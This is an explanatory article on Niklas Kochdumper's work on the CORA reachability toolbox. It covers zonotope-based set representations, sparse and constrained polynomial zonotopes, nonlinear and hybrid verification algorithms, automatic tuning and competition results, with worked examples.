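# Niklas Kochdumper's contributions to the CORA toolbox for reachability analysis

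## What CORA does and which parts Kochdumper worked on

CORA, the COntinuous Reachability Analyzer, is an open-source MATLAB toolbox for proving that physical systems under computer control behave safely. It comes from Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Given a mathematical model of a car, a robot or a chemical plant, CORA computes sets that provably contain every state the system can reach. A state is the list of numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) that describes the system at one moment. Niklas Kochdumper earned his doctorate in Althoff's group and has co-written the toolbox's manual since the 2018 edition. He has contributed ways of storing sets, algorithms that compute reachable sets, and code for stating safety requirements. He also contributed a method for verifying neural networks, though colleagues did most of the work on that part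 of the toolbox.

### Reachable sets and enclosures

Engineers mostly check a design by simulation and testing. A simulation computes the single path that follows from one starting state and one course of disturbances, such as a particular pattern of wind gusts. A path that ends in a crash reveals a fault, but even after a thousand safe paths, infinitely many others remain unexamined, because starting states and disturbances vary continuously. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) say that simulation is useful for finding unforeseen behaviour but gives no formal guarantee.

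Reachability analysis deals with all the paths at once. Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states, U the set of allowed disturbances, and ξ(t; x₀, u) the state at time t after a start at x₀ under the disturbance u. The reachable set at time t is then

R(t) = { ξ(t; x₀, u) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and u(τ) ∈ U for every τ from 0 to t }.

For most kinds of system, nobody can compute this set exactly. Even for some very simple hybrid systems (systems that switch between modes with different dynamics), no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is certain to contain the exact set and is usually somewhat larger. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact set, so the model is safe under all allowed conditions. This proof applies only to the model, and Kochdumper notes on his research page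 that a real system always behaves slightly differently. Part of his other work concerns how much uncertainty a modeller must add to the model so that it covers the measurements.

A loose enclosure can cause false alarms. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C and the hottest state it can reach is 96 °C. An enclosure with a maximum of 98 °C proves that the reactor is safe. If the maximum is 103 °C, the user, who doesn't know the true figure, can't tell whether the reactor is unsafe or the enclosure is too loose. Kochdumper's dissertation, *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), describes how to compute an inner-approximation as well, which is a set that lies wholly inside the exact reachable set. If the inner-approximation touches the unsafe region, the violation is real.

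Looseness also accumulates. Many algorithms move forward in short time steps and compute each set from the previous one, so each step treats the surplus from earlier steps as part of the real set. This is called the wrapping effect. For example, take the square with corners at (±1, ±1) and a system that rotates every state by 45 degrees per step. After eight steps every state is back where it began, so the exact reachable set is the original square. But if the program can store only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, it must enclose the tilted square after the first step in a box with sides √2 times as long. In the next step it rotates that whole box, including the empty corners. After eight steps the sides are 16 times too long and the area is 256 times too large. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations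 of Reachable Sets*, note that an algorithm can avoid the effect by computing every set from the starting set instead of the previous one, but that this takes more computation.

### Zonotopes

The upright box fails in that example because a tilted box is no longer a box of the permitted kind. Zonotopes do not have this defect, and they are the workhorse of CORA. A zonotope consists of a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, gₚ, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

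Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : every βᵢ lies in [−1, 1] }.

In *Manual v2026*, Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues use an example in the plane with centre (1, 1) and generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). The first generator alone gives a line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Sliding that segment along (1, −1) in both directions sweeps out a square standing on its corner, and sliding the square along (1, 0) in both directions stretches it into a hexagon with corners (−2, 1), (0, −1), (2, −1), (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3). The hexagon can be stored as the eight coordinates of its centre and generators.

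Reachability algorithms mainly use two operations. The first, a linear map, multiplies every point of a set by the same matrix M. For a zonotope, only the centre and the generators have to be multiplied, because M(c + Σβᵢgᵢ) = Mc + Σβᵢ(Mgᵢ). With the matrix whose rows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5), the hexagon's centre moves to (1, −0.5) and its generators become (1, −0.5), (1, −1.5) and (1, −1). This takes four matrix-vector multiplications, and the result is exact.

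The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. An algorithm uses it to add every possible disturbance to every possible state. For zonotopes, the program also computes this exactly, by adding the centres and combining the two lists of generators. If the disturbance is a box centred at the origin with generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), the new set keeps the centre (1, −0.5) and has five generators.

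Polytopes, the general class of bounded flat-sided convex sets, can need much more computation and storage than zonotopes. In Kochdumper's comparison, the computation needed for a Minkowski sum grows linearly with the dimension for zonotopes and exponentially for polytopes in either of their usual forms. A zonotope with 50 generators in ten dimensions takes 510 numbers to store, while describing the same set by its flat faces can take about five billion, by the formula Kochdumper quotes.

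But every Minkowski sum lengthens the list of generators, so the program eventually has to replace the set with a larger one that has fewer generators. This step is called order reduction. A common method, from Antoine Girard, replaces the generators that are short or lie closest to a coordinate axis with a box. Suppose the program may keep only four generators in the example above. Girard's method merges (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) into a box with generators (1.5, 0) and (0, 1). The set extends no farther along either axis than before, but its area grows from 21 to 31. Order reduction can therefore bring back the wrapping effect, even though zonotopes rotate without loss.

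These operations are almost enough for a linear system, whose rate of change is a fixed matrix A times the state plus a disturbance. The algorithm that Wetzlinger and colleagues build on multiplies the current set by the matrix exponential e^(AΔt), which carries each state across a time step of length Δt. Safety must also hold between the two time points, so the algorithm next encloses both sets and all straight lines from one to the other, then enlarges the result because real paths curve. Finally, it adds a set that covers every possible effect of the disturbance. The user must choose the step length, the number of terms in the series that bounds the curvature, and the maximum number of generators.

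### The design of the toolbox

CORA separates the sets from the systems. It implements intervals, zonotopes, ellipsoids, polytopes and a dozen or so other set representations as classes that share the same commands, such as `M * S` for a linear map and `S1 + S2` for a Minkowski sum. Where a representation cannot express the exact result, CORA returns an enclosure. For example, linear maps are exact for zonotopes but not for intervals, while intersections are exact for intervals but not for zonotopes. Quadratic maps matter for nonlinear systems, but zonotopes and other convex sets generally cannot represent their results exactly. CORA can handle these maps with Kochdumper's sparse polynomial zonotopes.

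A second family of classes represents the systems, which can be linear or nonlinear, have uncertain parameters, run in continuous or discrete time, or include algebraic constraints alongside the differential equations. The nonlinear class also covers every linear system, but the developers keep a separate linear class because much faster algorithms exist for it. In a hybrid system, each mode is one of these systems with its own continuous dynamics, and each transition has a guard set, the states at which the system may switch. CORA stores guard sets with the same set classes it uses elsewhere. The toolbox's home page, *A Tool for Continuous Reachability Analysis*, also lists the verification of neural networks, both on their own and as controllers of a physical system.

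Much of this is older than Kochdumper's involvement. Althoff wrote the first lines of CORA in September 2006, according to the online version archive (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2023). *An Introduction to CORA 2015*, of which Althoff is the sole author, already sets out the exchangeable set classes, hybrid systems built from modes, and an early form of polynomial zonotope. The basic architecture is therefore Althoff's. The 2015 paper and the 2018 manual restrict CORA "solely" to enclosures, whereas the 2026 manual says "mainly" and includes a command for inner-approximations, which Kochdumper's dissertation covers in a long section.

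Users still have to choose CORA's settings. In the 2026 manual, Althoff and colleagues warn that poor parameters can produce an unacceptably loose enclosure where good ones would have given a reasonable result. CORA now has self-tuning algorithms for linear and nonlinear systems, but they still call for expert knowledge "to obtain optimal results" in the manual's disclaimer.

### Kochdumper's part in the record

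Kochdumper studied mechanical engineering and then robotics at TUM, and worked on his doctorate under Althoff from 2018 to 2021. He submitted his dissertation in September 2021, and the faculty accepted it in February 2022. By then he had moved to Stony Brook University as a postdoctoral researcher with Stanley Bak, where he stayed until 2023. He then held a second postdoctoral post with Eugene Asarin at Université Paris Cité, and became a junior professor at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in March 2025. He returned to TUM in early 2026 as Professor of Spacecraft Control. His TUM profile page, *Prof. Dr. Niklas Kochdumper*, dates the appointment to February, while the TUM School of Engineering and Design's interview, *Appointment with... Niklas Kochdumper*, gives 1 March.

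The *CORA 2018 Manual* has two authors, Althoff and Kochdumper. Mark Wetzlinger joins them in the *CORA 2020 Manual* and the *CORA 2021 Manual*, Tobias Ladner in *Manual v2024* and *Manual v2025*, and Maximilian Perschl in the 2026 edition. Kochdumper is listed second, after Althoff, in all six of these manuals, including those published after he left Munich.

For the code itself, CORA's contributors page counts the files in each module that a team member has worked on. These are the figures for the modules that matter most here:

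| Contributor | Sets | Continuous dynamics | Hybrid dynamics | Specifications | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Althoff | 189 | 161 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark Wetzlinger | 327 | 83 | 62 | 7 | 0 |
| Niklas Kochdumper | 283 | 57 | 35 | 58 | 10 |
| Tobias Ladner | 139 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 98 |
| Lukas Koller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Kochdumper ranks second to Wetzlinger in sets and hybrid dynamics, and third in continuous dynamics. He is also second in specifications, the formal statements of what a system must and must not do, behind Benedikt Seidl, who has 61. The neural network module is mostly the work of Ladner and Koller.

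These numbers don't measure shares of the work. Someone who corrected one line of a file is counted the same as someone who wrote all of it, and a file with three contributors is counted once for each of them. The counts also don't show dates or distinguish a central algorithm from a plotting routine, so Kochdumper's ten neural network files might be the start of the module or a few repairs. Signed publications are better evidence. Kochdumper states in his dissertation that all its methods are in CORA, with the code either already public or due in the next release, which ties particular algorithms to him much more firmly than the 283 files do. The references in the 2026 manual also help link features to people. The manual cites a 2025 paper by Kochdumper and colleagues in Paris for the new feature that identifies a model from data, and work by Koller, Ladner and Althoff for the improved neural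 network verification.

Kochdumper's role in running the project is less clear. CORA's contributors page acknowledges its administrators separately from the file counts, but on his research page Kochdumper says he is part of the developer team and doesn't mention being an administrator. An older directory entry, CPS-VO's *CORA*, lists Althoff and Kochdumper as the toolbox's contacts, while TUM's page on CORA lists Ladner.

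Kochdumper explains his motivation on his research page, where he calls the lack of safety guarantees a major concern with artificial intelligence, made worse because people often cannot tell what a network has learned in training. He repeats this concern in the 2026 interview, with reference to spaceflight, and proposes safety filters that check an AI system's decisions and correct the unsafe ones. He also wants verifiers that non-experts can run without tuning any parameters, and he presented one for linear systems in the 2022 paper with Wetzlinger, Bak and Althoff. At the end of the interview, he says that researchers should publish their code and scripts with their results to make their work reproducible, and that conferences could make this more binding than it is now. The International Conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control gave him its Best Repeatability Evaluation Award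 in 2020, 2021 and 2025.

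## Set representations: sparse and constrained polynomial zonotopes

Nonlinear dynamics usually turn a convex set of states into a curved one. A zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, so one that encloses the curved set also contains a lot of empty space. Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013 to reduce this empty space. Their generators can be multiplied by products of factors, such as α₁² or α₁α₂, as well as by single factors, and the same factor can appear in several products.

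Althoff's version stores a generator for every product of the factors up to a fixed total degree. Two factors and degree 2 give six products: 1, α₁, α₂, α₁², α₁α₂ and α₂². In general, p factors and degree μ give "μ + p choose p" products, or 30,045,015 for 20 factors and degree 10. Most of those generators may be zero, but the program still has to store and process them. Sets that stop at degree 2 are called quadratic zonotopes, and CORA used these until 2020.

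### The sparse form

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, store only the generators that a set actually uses. For each one they record which powers of which factors multiply it. The set is

PZ = { Σᵢ (Πₖ αₖ^E(k,i)) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼdⱼ : every αₖ and βⱼ lies in [−1, 1] }.

The vectors gᵢ are the columns of the generator matrix G, and the vectors dⱼ are the columns of the matrix G_I. The exponent matrix E has a row for every factor αₖ and a column for every gᵢ. Each dependent factor αₖ may multiply several generators, while each independent factor βⱼ multiplies only one. Calculations with the dependent part are exact but slow, while those with the independent part are fast but often enlarge the set.

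The paper's first example lies in the plane. Its dependent generators are (4, 4), (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2), with exponent columns (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), and it has one independent generator, (1, 0). Written out, its points are

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

The first term has only zero exponents, so it is a fixed point. The next two terms spread this point into a parallelogram with corners (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6), just as in a zonotope. The fourth term then shifts each point by an amount that depends on its position. The corner (7, 6), where both factors are 1, moves to (9, 8), while (3, 6), where α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 1, moves to (1, 4). The corner (5, 2) moves to (3, 0), and (1, 2) moves to (3, 4), which is inside the triangle formed by the other three. Finally, the independent generator extends the shape by 1 to the left and right. The resulting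 set contains (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint (1, 2), so no convex set can represent it exactly.

Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the saving with the one-dimensional set of all values of α₁ · α₂ · … · α₁₉ · α₂₀¹⁰. The sparse form needs one generator and a column of 20 exponents, which they compare with 30,045,015 generators in the old form. The saving is larger than this comparison shows, because the product has total degree 29, for which the old form would need about 28 trillion generators. The sparse form also needs no limit on the degree in advance.

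### Identifiers and exact addition

Kochdumper and Althoff also give every dependent factor an integer identifier so that the program can match factors shared by two sets, which matters whenever it adds sets. They note that Combastel and Zolghadri had used the same idea in state estimation.

With α between −1 and 1, the sets {α} and {α²} cover the intervals [−1, 1] and [0, 1]. If the two quantities are unrelated, the correct sum is the Minkowski sum, [−1, 2]. If both come from the same uncertain starting value, α is the same number in both sets, and the sum α + α² ranges only from −0.25 to 2. Kochdumper and Althoff call this second operation exact addition. To compute it, CORA lists the generators of both sets over their common factors and merges those with identical exponents. For a Minkowski sum, it gives all the factors new identifiers, which discards the connection between the sets. In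 n dimensions, exact addition takes on the order of n² log n operations, because CORA has to match factors and sort exponents, while the Minkowski sum takes on the order of n.

### Conversions and the quadratic map

Several older kinds of set are special cases of the sparse form. A zonotope is one in which every product is a single factor to the first power. For a bounded polytope, the program starts from the corners and joins them one after another, each time with a new factor λ that slides from a point s₁ to a point s₂ by the formula ½(1 + λ)s₁ + ½(1 − λ)s₂. Kochdumper uses a triangle with corners (2, 0), (−2, 2) and (0, −2) in his dissertation. It becomes

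(0, −0.5) + (1, −0.5)α₁ + (0, 1.5)α₂ + (1, −0.5)α₁α₂.

When α₂ is −1, the two terms with α₁ cancel and only the corner (0, −2) remains. A zonotope can't represent this triangle because zonotopes always have a centre of symmetry, which a triangle lacks.

Taylor models can also be converted exactly to polynomial zonotopes. A Taylor model is a polynomial over a box of variables, plus an interval that bounds the error. The conversion rescales the variables to run from −1 to 1, then turns the coefficients into dependent generators and the error interval into independent ones. Kochdumper and Althoff estimate that, in the worst case, the work this takes grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, as does the work of enclosing a polynomial zonotope in a polytope. Their statement that all operations take at most polynomial time is therefore too broad, though it holds for the operations that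 their reachability algorithm uses most.

The most important of these is the quadratic map, which computes sᵀQs for every point s of a set, once for each of m matrices Q. In one dimension, squaring every number in {1 + α} gives {1 + 2α + α²}, which is the interval [0, 4]. The sparse form stores this exactly. A zonotope cannot store α², so the program replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5α′, where α′ is a new factor. The resulting enclosure is [−1, 4], which includes negative values that the square cannot take. For the sparse form in general, the program multiplies the generators pairwise and adds their exponent columns. If the set has independent generators, the program treats their factors as dependent during the multiplication and then encloses all products that contain any of these factors in a zonotope, which makes the result somewhat too large.

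Assuming that the numbers of factors and generators grow in proportion to the dimension n, Kochdumper and Althoff derive a computational complexity on the order of n³m + n³ log n, where m is the number of outputs. They quote n⁴m for quadratic zonotopes. For a system with as many outputs as states, these become n⁴ and n⁵.

### Order reduction and restructuring

Squaring a set with 100 dependent generators gives 10,000 products, and up to 5,050 remain after the program merges duplicates. Repeating this over many time steps would produce too many generators to compute with, so the program must regularly reduce the set. It encloses the shortest generators in a zonotope, then reduces that zonotope to a box with a zonotope method such as Girard's. Products with high powers usually have short generators, so the program removes them first, which also keeps the exponents from growing without limit.

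But the generators of the new box are independent. Suppose the program merges the two shortest generators of the example in the plane, (2, 0)α₁ and (1, 0)β₁, into (3, 0)β₁. This saves one generator, but α₁ also occurs in the product α₁³α₂, and the two terms no longer vary together. At height 2, the reduced set begins at x = −0.5 instead of x = 2, so it includes the point (1, 2), which is outside the original set.

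Over many steps, more and more of the set's volume comes from independent generators, which the quadratic map encloses only loosely. Kochdumper and Althoff therefore add a "restructure" operation, which reduces the independent generators to a box and then gives each side of the box a new dependent factor with a new identifier. This doesn't restore the old dependencies, but CORA can then track the new factors exactly. Because restructuring usually enlarges the set, CORA does it only when the size of the independent part relative to the dependent part exceeds a threshold set by the user. Kochdumper writes in his dissertation that it would be very advantageous to have a method that lengthens the remaining dependent generators without adding independent ones.

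### Constrained polynomial zonotopes

Sparse polynomial zonotopes have no exact intersection or union. An algorithm needs intersections when, for example, a measurement rules out some of the possible states, and unions when it has to combine the results of two branches of a computer program. Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*, obtain both by restricting the values that the factors may take. (*Acta Informatica* published the paper in 2023.) Scott and colleagues had already done this for ordinary zonotopes with linear equations. Kochdumper and Althoff allow polynomial equations:

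CPZ = { c + Σᵢ (Πₖ αₖ^E(k,i)) gᵢ : Σⱼ (Πₖ αₖ^R(k,j)) aⱼ = b, every αₖ lies in [−1, 1] }.

The matrix R holds the exponents of the constraints, as E does for the generators. There is no separate independent part.

A disc is a simple example. The points (1, 0)α₁ + (0, 1)α₂ fill a square. The constraint α₁² + α₂² − 0.5α₃ = 0.5 reduces this square to exactly the disc of radius 1, because α₃ occurs nowhere else and α₁² + α₂² runs from 0 to 1 as α₃ runs from −1 to 1. Every ellipsoid can be converted in the same way.

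To intersect two sets, CORA keeps the first and adds an equation requiring its points to lie in the second as well. For example, the intervals [−1, 1] and [0, 4] can be written as {α₁} and {2 + 2α₂}, with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. The equation is then α₁ = 2 + 2α₂, which can be satisfied only when α₁ is between 0 and 1, so the intersection is [0, 1].

To represent the union of two sets, CORA introduces two new factors, σ and τ, with the constraint στ = 1. Since neither can exceed 1 in absolute value, they are either both 1 or both −1. When they are 1, a further equation sets the factors of the second set to zero, and the centre is c₁. When they are −1, the equation sets the factors of the first set to zero, and the centre is c₂.

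Kochdumper and Althoff compare ten kinds of set on seven operations, and only constrained polynomial zonotopes have an explicit formula for all seven. The operation they call the convex hull joins the points of two sets by straight lines, which gives the true convex hull if both sets are convex, but not always otherwise. Kochdumper's dissertation uses constrained polynomial zonotopes to analyze a short program that takes any x and y between 0 and 1 and runs through a loop three times. On each pass, CORA splits the set of possible values along the curve y = x², applies a linear map to one part and a quadratic map to the other, and unites the results. The computation takes 5.56 seconds and gives the exact set of possible values.

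Constrained polynomial zonotopes can become large. The formula for the union turns two unconstrained sets with 20 factors each into a set with 42 factors and more than 880 constraint terms, whose exponents alone come to about 37,000 numbers. Kochdumper names this growth as a problem for both of his polynomial representations and calls good reduction methods "crucial". In another of his examples, which tracks an aeroplane by radar, the program has to reduce both the generators and the constraints in every time step, but it still takes only 3.3 seconds to process 4 seconds of flight. For hybrid systems, he uses sparse polynomial zonotopes "for computational reasons" and leaves the constrained kind to future work.

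A formula for the intersection also doesn't show whether the intersection is empty, which a safety proof must establish. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) proves that deciding whether a polynomial zonotope intersects a half-space is NP-hard, even if the zonotope's polynomials contain only simple products such as α₁α₂. A fast test for whether a constrained polynomial zonotope is empty would solve this problem too, so almost certainly no such test is fast in every case. The paper also shows that the standard method, which encloses the set and splits it where the enclosure is too loose, can become less accurate after a split. It gives conditions under which repeated refinement does converge to the true set.

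### The Z-representation of polytopes

Kochdumper's third representation is only for polytopes. In the triangle above, no factor has a power higher than one, so a list of the factors for each generator (here 1, then 2, then 1 and 2) can replace the exponent matrix. For polytopes that resemble zonotopes, this is often more compact than a list of corners or faces. It also helps with range bounding, which is computing guaranteed limits for a function's values. For one function on the triangle, interval arithmetic over the surrounding box gives limits of −25.25 and 18.75. Rewriting the function in terms of α₁ and α₂ changes these to −26.25 and 9.75, a narrower range overall. Taylor models then give −14.888 and 1.410, each within about 0.001 of the true value.

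### In the toolbox and in later work

Taylor models were the first of these sets added to CORA, in the 2018 version, and were joint work by Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper. Sparse polynomial zonotopes replaced quadratic zonotopes in CORA 2020. In the 2026 manual, Althoff and colleagues list polynomial and constrained polynomial zonotopes among the basic set representations, and Taylor models among the tools for range bounding. Restructuring has its own section, but the table of contents has no entry for the Z-representation.

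The 2026 version also adds a certificate to CORA's check of whether one set contains another. The certificate distinguishes a negative result from an inconclusive one, whereas earlier versions returned "false" for both. For polynomial zonotopes, the containment checks in Kochdumper's dissertation take exponential time, which restricts them to low dimensions, and he calls for better methods. Gheorghe, Stoican and Alanwar (2026) address this problem for constrained polynomial zonotopes in *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case*.

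The reduction method that Kochdumper wanted does not seem to have appeared yet. *RAZeR* (2026) addresses how to reduce ordinary zonotopes. Progress there could help indirectly, since one step in reducing a polynomial zonotope is to reduce a zonotope. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses the sparse definition but returns to a fixed limit on the total degree, and stores the remaining error as a box of independent generators.

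*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) offers a possible alternative that draws on both constrained polynomial zonotopes and hybrid zonotopes. In a hybrid zonotope, some factors may take only the values −1 and 1, so the definition already includes the switch that Kochdumper and Althoff build from the equation στ = 1.

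## Reachability algorithms for nonlinear and hybrid systems

CORA's main algorithm for strongly nonlinear systems originated with Althoff. In 2008, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss published conservative linearization, which replaces the nonlinear dynamics with a linear system in each time step and treats the difference as an extra disturbance. Althoff's 2013 paper on polynomial zonotopes extended this to conservative polynomialization, which also keeps quadratic or higher-order terms and so leaves a smaller error. Kochdumper and Althoff adapted the 2013 algorithm to sparse polynomial zonotopes with what they describe as slight changes.

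### One time step

Suppose a system follows x′ = f(x), where x′ is the rate of change of the state, and the program has just computed the set R of possible states at the start of a step. Without disturbances, and with terms up to the quadratic, the step goes as follows:

1. The program expands f in a Taylor series around a point. The first derivatives give a matrix A and the second derivatives give a quadratic term. The third derivatives serve to bound the remainder, which covers everything else.
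2. It applies the quadratic map to R and adds the constant terms. The result, V, contains the values of f(x) − Ax at the start of the step, apart from the remainder.
3. It needs an error set that contains all values of f(x) − Ax during the whole step. To compute this set, it must know where the states go, but to compute where they go, it needs the error set. It therefore takes the error set of the previous step as a guess and enlarges it a little.
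4. With this guess, it computes a region for the states during the step, and then the error set over that region. If the guess contains the new error set, the program goes on. If not, it enlarges the new set and tries again.
5. It computes the states at the end of the step as e^(AΔt)R ⊞ Γ(Δt)V ⊕ P. The matrix Γ(Δt) converts a constant rate of change into its effect after a time Δt. The set P covers the remainder and any change in the quadratic term during the step.
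6. It applies order reduction and, if necessary, restructuring, and starts the next step from the result.

The check in step 4 guarantees that no state leaves the region. A state could leave only if the error first exceeded the guess, and the error never exceeds the guess inside the region. In Kochdumper and Althoff's experiments, the program needed one to three attempts.

Their main change is in step 5, where ⊞ stands for exact addition and ⊕ for the Minkowski sum. R and V depend on the same starting states, and exact addition preserves this connection.

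Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the benefit of sparse polynomial zonotopes with the system x′ = −x + x², a starting set from −1 to 1 and a single step of length 1. They write the starting set as {α} and expand around 0, which gives A = −1 and V = {α²}. Since e⁻¹ is about 0.368, the update is 0.368α + 0.632α². Zonotopes replace α² with 0.5 + 0.5α₂, where α₂ is a new factor, so the sum becomes 0.368α + 0.632(0.5 + 0.5α₂) and ranges from −0.368 to 1. Sparse polynomial zonotopes keep the α² term, and the sum ranges only from −0.054 to 1.

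The second interval, which Kochdumper and Althoff call exact, is exact only for the sum of these two terms. The true solution starting at −1 ends at −0.225, outside the interval. The first two terms treat x² as constant at its starting value of 1, although it falls to about 0.05 as the state approaches zero. The set P must account for this error, and it is also added to the zonotope result. The time steps used in practice are much shorter, so P is much smaller.

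### Four experiments

Kochdumper and Althoff tested the algorithm on four systems. The first was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system whose paths settle into a repeating loop, or limit cycle. They used the same settings for each kind of set. Only sparse polynomial zonotopes stayed tight enough to verify the cycle's stability without splitting sets into pieces and following each piece separately. Computing with them also took the longest, at 16.52 seconds, compared with 13.38 for quadratic zonotopes and 9.33 for ordinary zonotopes.

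Splitting takes a lot of computation in higher dimensions, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The second system was a car's drivetrain with 11 state variables, and the task was to prove that the engine torque is at least 59 newton metres from 1.5 seconds onwards. This took 15 seconds with sparse polynomial zonotopes, without splitting. Both other methods needed splitting, and took 93 seconds with quadratic zonotopes and 221 seconds with ordinary zonotopes. Kochdumper and Althoff took this problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, but halved the width of the starting set. The drivetrain's dynamics are linear in each mode, and only the technique used for the mode switches, which came from Bak, Bogomolov and Althoff, made them nonlinear.

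The third system, also from ARCH-COMP, was a spacecraft docking with a space station. It has four state variables and three modes: approaching, attempting the rendezvous and aborting. During the attempt, the spacecraft must stay inside a cone and below 3.3 metres per minute, and after an abort it must not hit the station. The new algorithm verified these requirements in 10.1 seconds. In the 2019 competition, CORA had taken 11.8 seconds with zonotopes, and the other four tools had taken between 18.7 and 295 seconds. The participants had measured those times on their own computers, so small differences, such as the 1.7 seconds between the two CORA results, mean little.

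The last experiment tested how computation time grows with the number of variables. For a model of a gene network, the algorithm took 6 seconds with 12 variables and 122 seconds with 48. This is about 20 times as long for four times as many variables, far from exponential growth. Kochdumper and Althoff did not test the other kinds of set on this model.

### Subsets, guard sets and inner-approximations

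dblp's *Niklas Kochdumper*, a bibliography page, lists three papers from 2020 in which Kochdumper and his co-authors extended these methods. Kochdumper brings them together in his dissertation, and he published the code for each in an online capsule that reproduces the results.

The first paper, with Bastian Schürmann and Althoff, extracts subsets of a reachable set. A user who has computed the reachable set for all starting states may want to know where only some of them lead. This would normally take a new computation, but with sparse polynomial zonotopes the program can restrict the factors instead, because they still record which starting state leads to which result. In the example above, the starting states from 0.5 to 1 correspond to values of α from 0.5 to 1, for which 0.368α + 0.632α² runs from 0.342 to 1. The program then adds the P it has already computed. In the zonotope version,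 the factor α₂ is no longer tied to the starting state, so the same restriction gives the looser range from 0.184 to 1. In his dissertation, Kochdumper calls the extraction "very efficient" and devotes an appendix to how sparse polynomial zonotopes preserve these dependencies.

The second paper, with Althoff, deals with hybrid systems. When a reachable set meets a guard set, some of its states arrive earlier than others, and the program has to collect all the states that reach the guard as the starting set for the next mode. Good zonotope methods already exist for flat guards. If the guard is curved, such as a circle around a point, the intersection is usually curved too, and a convex set encloses it poorly. Kochdumper and Althoff's method accepts guards defined by a nonlinear equation and encloses the intersection in a sparse polynomial zonotope. They used it for the mode switches in the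 10.1-second spacecraft proof. They say the best method depends on the system, and they list two alternatives: enclosing the set in a zonotope first, or using older techniques that avoid computing the intersection.

The third paper, also with Althoff, computes inner-approximations, which contain only states that the system can reach. In the one-dimensional example, solutions of x′ = −x + x² never cross, so the exact reachable set lies between the end points of the solutions that start at −1 and 1. If the program can use enclosures to prove that the first ends between −0.23 and −0.22 and the second at 1, then every number from −0.22 to 1 must be reachable. In higher dimensions, the boundary of the starting set replaces the two end points. The sets in the 2020 paper can be non-convex, which matters because a convex set inside a crescent, for example, leaves out most of it. The dissertation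 also extends the method to systems with uncertain inputs.

Kochdumper states that the computation time of all his reachability algorithms grows only polynomially with the dimension, and that they outperformed earlier approaches on several numerical examples.

### Automatic tuning

Kochdumper and Althoff found that the length of the time step matters most among these algorithms' settings, since shorter steps give tighter sets but take longer to compute. The threshold for restructuring can also have a large effect. They set it to 0.01 for the Van der Pol oscillator and to 1 for the spacecraft and the gene network, and aimed to automate the tuning in later work.

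Wetzlinger led most of that work. He is the first author and Kochdumper the second on a 2020 paper with Althoff about tuning the settings for linear systems while the algorithm runs, and on two papers from 2022 and 2023 with Stanley Bak and Althoff about fully automated verification of linear systems. The algorithm in the 2022 paper, which covers inner- and outer-approximations, chooses the settings so that the enclosure stays within a given distance of the exact set. Because this distance is known, the algorithm can also shrink the enclosure to get an inner-approximation. It then tightens both sets until either the enclosure avoids all unsafe states or the inner-approximation touches one. In the earlier reactor example, the loose enclosure would lead to a more precise computation instead of a false alarm. The 2023 paper uses support functions, which give the extent of a set in any chosen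 direction.

Kochdumper was the first author of another 2023 paper, with Bak, on fully automated verification of linear systems against requirements in signal temporal logic. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions that involve time, such as reaching a target within ten seconds and then staying there.

For nonlinear systems, CORA's tuning method comes from a 2022 paper by Wetzlinger, Kulmburg, Le Penven and Althoff, without Kochdumper.

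### Results at ARCH-COMP

The experiments so far come from the people who developed the methods. ARCH-COMP is more independent. Tool developers agree on a set of problems, and each team chooses the settings for its own tool. Independent evaluators check that the results can be repeated, and the code is public. The linear and nonlinear categories do not rank the tools, and according to their reports, the choice of problems may favour some tools.

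Kochdumper co-wrote the reports for both categories in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but is not listed as an author after that. In the nonlinear category, the authors from Munich were Althoff and Wetzlinger from 2021 (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*) to 2024 (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*). Althoff and Maximilian Perschl ran CORA in 2025 and 2026. Other people therefore produced the recent results, using a toolbox that includes Kochdumper's code.

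*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) compares CORA with JuliaReach, a toolbox written in Julia, on eight problems in the linear category, all run on the same machine. The same two tools had entered in 2025. One problem is a good test of automatic tuning because the evaluation server generates random systems that the developers have never seen and places unsafe sets close to the reachable set. CORA solved all six instances, which had between 10 and 5,000 state variables, in at most 46 seconds each. The report lists JuliaReach times only for the three smallest. JuliaReach was faster on the first, at 0.18 seconds against CORA's 5.72, but took 779 seconds on the third, against CORA's 37.

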